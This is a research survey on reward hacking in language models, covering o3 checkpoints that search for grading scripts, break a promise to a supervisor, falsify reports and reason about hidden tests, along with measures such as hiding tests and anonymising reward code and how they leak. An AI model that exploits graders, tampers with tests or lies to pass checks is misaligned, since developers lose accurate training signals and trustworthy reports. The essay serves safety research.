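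Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, came closer to testing reward code. They gave versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku simple programming problems along with the grading code, which had a weakness described in its comments. The ordinary version of Haiku tried to exploit the weakness in only 0.02% of cases. Its only reinforcement learning had rewarded the format of its answers, which gave it little incentive to act on the grading code. The contrast with o3 suggests that training has a large effect on what a model does with scoring text, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

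### Scoring files in the workspace

A model working on a programming task can often open the tests used to grade its work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation on a small scale with an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model sees a solution file and a test file, and its training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, so they can tell when a model has passed by tampering with the files.

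Eight small models trained on a puzzle with reinforcement learning could all read exactly what the test checked. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle, so access to the scoring code was not enough to make a model exploit it.

Khalifa and colleagues took models that had not cheated and first trained them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Several of them then learned to cheat within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. The test file already contained the rules of the puzzle, so the cheating probably didn't come from misunderstanding the goal. The examples taught these models how to pass the tests without reaching that goal.

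Larger models sometimes search for the grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints with command-line access searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. In one case, a model found a hidden grading file that checked for a particular code pattern, then added that pattern to its answer, although it had nothing to do with the task. The model learned from the file what to include, but not why it would be desirable. Searching is weaker evidence than adding such a pattern, since a model can come across a grading file while exploring a project for ordinary reasons.

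Developers can try to prevent this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing files and project history that could reveal the reference solution, and grading each answer in a separate environment.

### Documents about what graders reward

A model can also learn about its grader from documents in its training data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will act on such information without ever being rewarded for it. The study repeats an experiment from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

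The model first read synthetic documents (text that a language model writes to look like ordinary articles) about 52 fictional biases in reward models, which score answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper that examined the original model, lists several of these biases, including higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't suit the dish, and for Spanish answers that contain a colour word.

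Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer answers that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage, including the one about colour words, and removed any training examples where those five seemed to apply. The trained model still exploited the five more often. It had learned about them from the documents, and the pairs had apparently taught it a general habit of producing what reward models score highly.

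The habit depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate only high-scoring answers, without low-scoring ones for comparison, it exploited the five held-out biases less often than it had after reading the documents alone. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that imitating these answers taught the model not to exploit those biases.

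They also described new biases in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference for a feature such as bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. If the model's behavior was aimed at reward models in particular, it should have followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to, for example, an academic reviewer. For Llama, the difference was small and within the margin of error. For a version based on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

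Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about a fictional Claude that either often exploits its rewards or never does. In their largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward exploitation from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic later training removed most of the effect. But because these documents describe how a model behaves, the models may just have been imitating the Claude they had read about. To find out how a model uses information about its grader, researchers need documents that don't describe the model's own behaviour.

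### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wrote documents of that kind to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower, because a model can learn one trick for passing tests without representing a grader at all.

Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write them. The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model is trying to please the grader or has concluded that users like comprehensions too. The researchers had this problem in early tests, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership would endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

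They solved it by setting two parties against each other. One copy of a model reads documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, the longer way of building a list. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

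Here *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬*f* is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other party. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that favoured users and near zero for one that ignored both parties.

The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control. The three features were comprehensions, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. These are matters of style, so the only strong reason for a model to use one option over the other is that somebody prefers it. About 4,600 documents supported each belief.

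These documents stand in for reward code, but they state a grader's preferences in ordinary English. They include made-up screencast scripts, company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. A model can learn the preferences from them without following a formula, comparing weights or noticing that a penalty shrinks when it should grow. The study therefore measures what a model does with a belief about its grader, not how accurately it would form that belief from a program.

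### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all from before any safety training. They trained 36 models from each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every feature and both directions, and ran them on 14 coding tests. The average gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one for every pair that included the grader, but changed much less for pairs without it, such as users against leadership. This makes it unlikely that the late checkpoint had simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

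The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping a promise. It was smaller on two other tests that the researchers examined closely, and the evidence there was mixed. These results all come from a single training run.

The promise test also allowed a more serious measurement. To get the permissions it needs, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had read the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

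| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages can't move far when they are already close to 0 or 100, so for the style tests Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1 - p_2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates in the grader gap. For the promise test, the formula gives about 0.75 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. When the model believes that the grader rewards finishing, the odds of a broken promise roughly double at the early checkpoint and increase almost 70-fold at the late one.

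The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so that rate does not show that the documents taught it to lie. The documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more, making it keep its word most of the time. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

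### Does the method measure what it should?

To check the method on models with known preferences, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between the grader and users. The version trained to please users did worse, still leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak training of that version.

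A more independent check used two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models had learned to pass by interfering with the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. None of the documents mentioned tampering with tests, so the models had learned something more general than the tampering that had earned them reward.

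The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean that the model had not learned what the documents said. Random variation between training runs seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with slightly different selections of documents, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other.

The researchers had good reason not to put the same information in the prompt. When they did, both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but the gaps did not consistently grow between the early and late checkpoints. With the conflict in the user's message, the gap against the leadership was 50 points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one. The models also often ignored the stated preferences unless another instruction made them consider each party. GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, had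 gaps of 19 and 40 points in one version of the test. Both gaps became slightly negative when the researchers added a short tag that tends to make models consider whether they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may respond to what it infers the testers are looking for.

### Reasoning about a grader nobody has described

Models also reason about possible graders when the prompt doesn't mention any. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya published a study of this, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's research blog. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests that might run after the model submits its answer.

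Metagaming became more common over the same stretch of o3's training, both on tests of alignment and on difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts with an explicit remark that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because on the test about falsified reports, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

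The model's guesses were often elaborate and could be wrong. A model could in principle recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, and still conclude that obedience earns the reward. On one test, the model came to think that a wider range of things might earn reward as training went on. Text that shows how it is scored gives such a model something definite to use instead of guesses, which may be why the late checkpoint put so much effort into decoding a hint.

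Later alignment training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts between the late checkpoint and the released o3. On the falsified reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight there or only stopped writing about it. They confirmed visible metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from ordinary use.

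### Knowing the grader and knowing the purpose

A grader might run a sorting function on five lists and give a point for each correct result. A model that reads the grader knows which five results earn points. The grader doesn't require the function to sort a sixth list, but almost any programmer would assume the function should, because people use a few tests to check that a program works in general. The model has to add that assumption itself, much as inverse reward design has to add a theory of how designers choose rewards.

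A capable language model should often be able to infer what the designers intended from what it has read about programmers. Models also readily reason from one party's wishes to another's, as the model that connected EU law with OpenAI's leadership did. In one of Hu and colleagues' transcripts, a model called the weakness in its grading code a "potential exploit", so it evidently recognised that the designers didn't intend anyone to use it. Good names and comments in the code would help a model infer the immediate goal, but rarely the reason behind the task.

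A model can also infer the designers' intent incorrectly. The model invented the link between EU law and the leadership's wishes. In the comments on the toy environment, a participant who had studied the o3 checkpoint reports that it often talked itself into misconduct by deciding that the developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. Such a model misunderstands the designers' purpose. A model that relied on misleading names in real reward code could also be wrong about what the code rewards.

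There is also good evidence that a model can know what its developers want and still follow the grader. In one transcript of the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership treats any lie or broken commitment as a failure, even if the agent completes the task. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, reasoned that the grader's tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to hide its odd habits, it told a user that reward models favoured these habits and that the biases did not reflect what people actually prefer. It may have been repeating the documents, but it could state this difference and still exploited the biases.

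It is less clear how often this happens, because Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts as illustrations. On their four main coding tests, the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned those of users or the leadership. The model may therefore have given many of the answers that favoured the grader without thinking of the developers' wishes, even though it had read about them. The grader gap doesn't distinguish these answers from ones where the model considered the developers' purpose and overrode it.

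Asking the model what each party wants doesn't fully settle the matter. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership had read that EU law prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers for-loops. When the researchers asked what EU law prefers, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. In many of the wrong answers, it correctly stated both preferences in its reasoning, then chose the answer it thought would please the leadership. After training on the EU documents alone, the model was right every time.

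Good behaviour is ambiguous for a similar reason. In one of the prompt-based tests, a model sided with users over the stated grader, but it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. Someone who saw only the answer would have counted it as respect for the users' wishes.

Commenters on the toy environment disagree about such a model's ultimate aims. One argues that a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid such blatant exploitation because it would expose the model, so the o3 checkpoint was probably pursuing only the immediate reward. Another replies that nothing in its training had penalized misconduct, so a model with longer-term aims might have behaved the same way. The second argument seems stronger for this checkpoint, which had not yet been through safety training. The checkpoint's reasoning was also so long and tangled that it could support almost any interpretation.

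Comparing the two o3 checkpoints is more informative than reading any single transcript. Both read the same documents about what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, but the grader had far more influence on whether the late checkpoint kept its promise. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor the other explanations they tested could account for the growth they measured on the style tests. If they are right, reinforcement learning mainly changed how much weight the model gave to the grader, and a clearer statement of the designers' purpose would not necessarily have changed what it did.

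## Can a system be trained without exposing its designers' purposes to it?

If a language model can use what it reads about its grader to get around its developers' wishes, the developers could give it less to read. Some AI safety researchers had already gone much further and proposed building systems that learn very little about people, for reasons set out in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). The essay is about artificial general intelligence and doesn't mention reward code, but the same reasons apply to a reward program with good names and comments, because it is a small description of what some people want.

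### The case for withholding a purpose

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers test it on made-up cities, and its designs look sensible. If the AI has learned about transit but not about what people find convincing, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned to predict human approval, the design may look good only because the AI aimed for approval.

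Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and every good design passes inspection. If flawed designs pass 10% of the time, the chance that a passing design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the AI knows enough about the inspectors to get flawed designs past them 80% of the time, that chance drops to 56%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences might pursue whatever people most want to prevent. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for an AI to hide its activity.

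In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), an edited conversation, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah disagrees with much of this. He argues that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, since a physics system needs little such knowledge and a marketing system needs a lot. Shah accepts that overseers give a system extra information about people when they comment on its reasoning and not just its results, but he wants to keep such oversight because he expects it to make systems much safer. He also doubts that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect anyone for long, because a far more capable system with goals of its own could learn about them quickly.

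By then, Garrabrant's main argument had changed. He expected that overseers could tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people much more easily than they could tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A system that never models people might therefore be easier to monitor. He was confident that this approach deserved more attention, but not that it was safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise another objection, which matters more for reward code. Explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about. A system that knows the purpose behind its reward might allow for what is missing, as inverse reward design tries to do. Withholding the purpose prevents this as well as misuse. Eureka's robot policies could neither allow for what is missing nor misuse the purpose, so withholding it from them loses nothing.

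### Passing on only the number

The most direct way to withhold the designers' purposes is to compute the reward in a separate process (a running program with its own memory) and send only the total to the training algorithm. The algorithm then doesn't receive the names, comments or components. This does not impair Eureka's policies, since their training would be the same if everything in the reward code were renamed.

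The policy can still learn from the reward values, its observations and the rule for ending an episode. Designers also influence the result from outside the training run. If they keep changing the reward and retraining until a policy passes their inspection, the policy they accept may not do what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that this process favours systems that fool the inspectors, even if the systems don't model people. They think the effect is weaker than when a system optimises for approval directly.

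Grading is harder to keep separate from coding agents, which are language models that use tools to work on software, because they can change things on the machine where the grading happens. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of such agents, adds the rubric (the written grading criteria) to the agent's workspace only after the agent's turn ends. It first stops any processes the agent left running, since one of them could read the rubric and alter the answer. It takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file the agent could have edited.

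A reward can reflect a judgement about what the designers intended even when it is only a number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using another model to examine answers that passed the tests, and giving zero reward to those it classified as successful cheating. The agent being trained received no explanation, but its rewards depended partly on what somebody considered cheating.

### Keeping the files out of reach

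Developers can also remove the tests from the agent's working files. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures the effect with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. But it also lowered performance on the original tasks, which a model can pass without cheating, probably because tests show details that the instructions omit.

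Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the legitimate performance. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

A project's history can also reveal what its developers wanted, since programmers often explain a change when they record it. *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, replaced each project's history with a single entry and disabled network access to hide reference solutions. This would also remove any recorded reasons for changes. The agent still has the instruction, the names used in the project and the documentation. It can also speculate about a grader that nobody has described, as o3 did.

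### Keeping reward code out of the training text

A language model could also encounter reward code in its training data. That data can't include a reward program written after it was collected, so the concern is mainly about old reward code that developers reuse and new code published before the next model is trained.

Finding every copy of a file's contents is harder than excluding the file itself. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *More Context, Mixed Results*, when they needed Java programs that language models hadn't been trained on. They chose recent projects, nearly all created after August 2025, and compared them with the public training data of OLMo 3.1, which ends in December 2024. No whole file matched, but some methods (functions that belong to a class) did, so they removed about 200 methods from each version of their dataset, out of roughly 58,000.

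So a project can be newer than a model's training data and still contain code from that data. The comparison looked for exact matches after standardising the syntax, so it could have missed edited copies. The comparison was possible only for OLMo, because the developers of the other two models in the study haven't published their training data.

Removing every copy of a reward program from the training data would still leave everything else the model reads about robots, cabinets and the people who use them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video, but that approach can't be used to build a language model.

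### What survives anonymisation

When a system needs the scoring code itself, for example to check its work, developers can share an anonymised copy, like the version of Eureka's cabinet program called `f0`. Replacing variable names still leaves several other clues to the designers' purposes.

Calls to software libraries can hint at what a program's variables represent. According to the survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), some older tools use these calls to name variables. If a program passes two variables to `strcpy`, a standard function for copying text, one must be the source and the other the destination. The `torch.norm` calls in `f0` hint at positions in the same way.

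Text inside quotation marks also tends to survive, because a tool that renames variables may not change it. The invented drawer program returns its components under the labels `"reach"`, `"pull"`, `"effort"` and `"opened"`, which could remain even if someone renamed every variable. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* describes how language models rebuild missing names from such text, from what they learned in training, or both.

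Numbers can also reveal purpose. For example, a constant of 9.81 suggests gravity, and therefore something that has weight or could fall. Changing the units can disguise some constants. The cabinet program rewards opening the drawer with the term e^(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open, and the task counts as a success at x = 0.39. If u is the same distance in units of 0.37, the term becomes e^(7.4u) and the threshold becomes about 1.05. Neither number resembles the depth of a drawer. But the coefficient times the threshold is 7.8 in both versions, so the size of the reward at the threshold can still be calculated.

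The most revealing remnants are probably names defined outside the reward code. Text2Reward's reward code can call an environment function named `check_grasp`. Changing that name only in the reward code would break the program, so the developers would also have to rename the function in the environment, or else define a meaningless alias for it in a file the system can't read.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of such external names by adding a line that gives each one a placeholder, and then using the placeholder in the rest of the program. Since the extra line could itself confuse a model, they compared the results with anonymised programs that had a similar but useless block of code. The table shows how often models correctly judged whether a description matched a program:

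| Model | Placeholders and useless code | External names also replaced where used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.1% | 85.9% | −2.3 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.6% | 83.7% | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 75.5% | −3.8 points |

Summaries also became slightly worse for all four models. These drops probably understate how informative external names are, because each original name still appeared once, in the added line. The control is also imperfect, because the useless code alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 14 points on programs with their original names.

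### How many names can a model recover?

Language models can also guess the names that developers have removed. Queyrut and colleagues ran 51 Java projects through three tools that replace names with short, meaningless ones, then asked models to restore them. Names from external libraries stayed readable. The table shows the percentage of names that each model recovered exactly, given increasing amounts of the anonymised code:

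| Code the model could read | Qwen3 30B | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 5.7 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| An outline of its class as well | 7.5 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| The whole class | 8.4 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| Also the methods it calls or that call it | 8.4 | 6.5 | 16.4 |

The best result, 16.4%, counts only exact matches, so it leaves out names that give away just as much as the original. In one example, a model wrote `logger` where the original was `log`. *REBENCH* (Won, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. When DeepSeek could draw on code from the rest of the project, it recovered 10.4% of method names exactly and 32.9% of field names. Fields are variables that belong to an object, such as the gripper position in Text2Reward's description of a robot.

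Adding code as context helped DeepSeek considerably, even though that code was also anonymised. Anonymising a reward function would achieve much less if the simulator's code were also available with all its original names.

Compiling a program into machine code removes more information than renaming does. Won and colleagues tested how well seven models with 13 to 15 billion parameters could guess the names removed from compiled C programs. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1 and gave credit for synonyms. For variable names in programs compiled for a common type of processor, most models scored just above 0.1 when the compiler had not optimised the program, and all scored around 0.05 when it had. Larger models would probably do better.

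Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a similar contrast when summarizing decompiled code. Their summaries scored 44.2 when they replaced the names after decompiling, but only 11.3 when they removed the names from the compiled program before decompiling. The second score is low partly because the decompiler often cut functions from these programs short, and because there were far fewer of them to train on.

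Training on similar code also helped the model. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues removed near-duplicate functions from their dataset and retrained the model, its score for code with placeholders fell from 44.2 to 25.4. A model trained on a published reward program may likewise recognise an anonymised copy without working out what it does.

A developer could therefore share a compiled scoring program instead of anonymised source code. Compiling would hide most of the words, but an agent that can run the program without limit can still try different inputs and learn how the numerical reward changes.

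### Keeping a readable copy

Anonymising the only copy of a reward program would do more harm than good. People need the names to notice mistakes such as the speed penalty that shrinks at high speeds. GPT-4 also needs labelled components when it revises a program, and Eureka's scores fell by more than a quarter without the component values.

Designers can keep the reward code for a small robot policy readable without showing it to the policy. Eureka already sends the reward components to GPT-4 and only the total to the training algorithm, so the program can keep all its names and comments. Designers don't need a second version of the code, which could stop matching the first. If some other system needs an anonymised copy, a script can generate it from the readable program and check that both return the same rewards for the same states.

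This arrangement is much harder to maintain with a language model. A robot policy cannot open files, but a coding agent may need broad access to them, and o3 sometimes used that access to search for grading scripts. The same model might also write a reward program and later be trained with it. The developers would then have to keep the conversation in which it wrote the program out of its prompts, files and training data.

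A cabinet-opening policy can learn from numbers alone, but a language model that assists programmers has to read the request, which usually states at least the immediate goal. The assistant would be useless if it didn't know the goal, and it would have a harder time handling whatever the request left out if it didn't know the reason for it.

Developers of language models therefore have more reason to hide the grader than to hide the purpose. A hidden test can still check whether a model did what the user wanted, and the model can't tailor its answer to a test it hasn't read. If hiding the tests also hides a legitimate requirement, as probably happened in ImpossibleBench, developers can add that requirement to the instructions.
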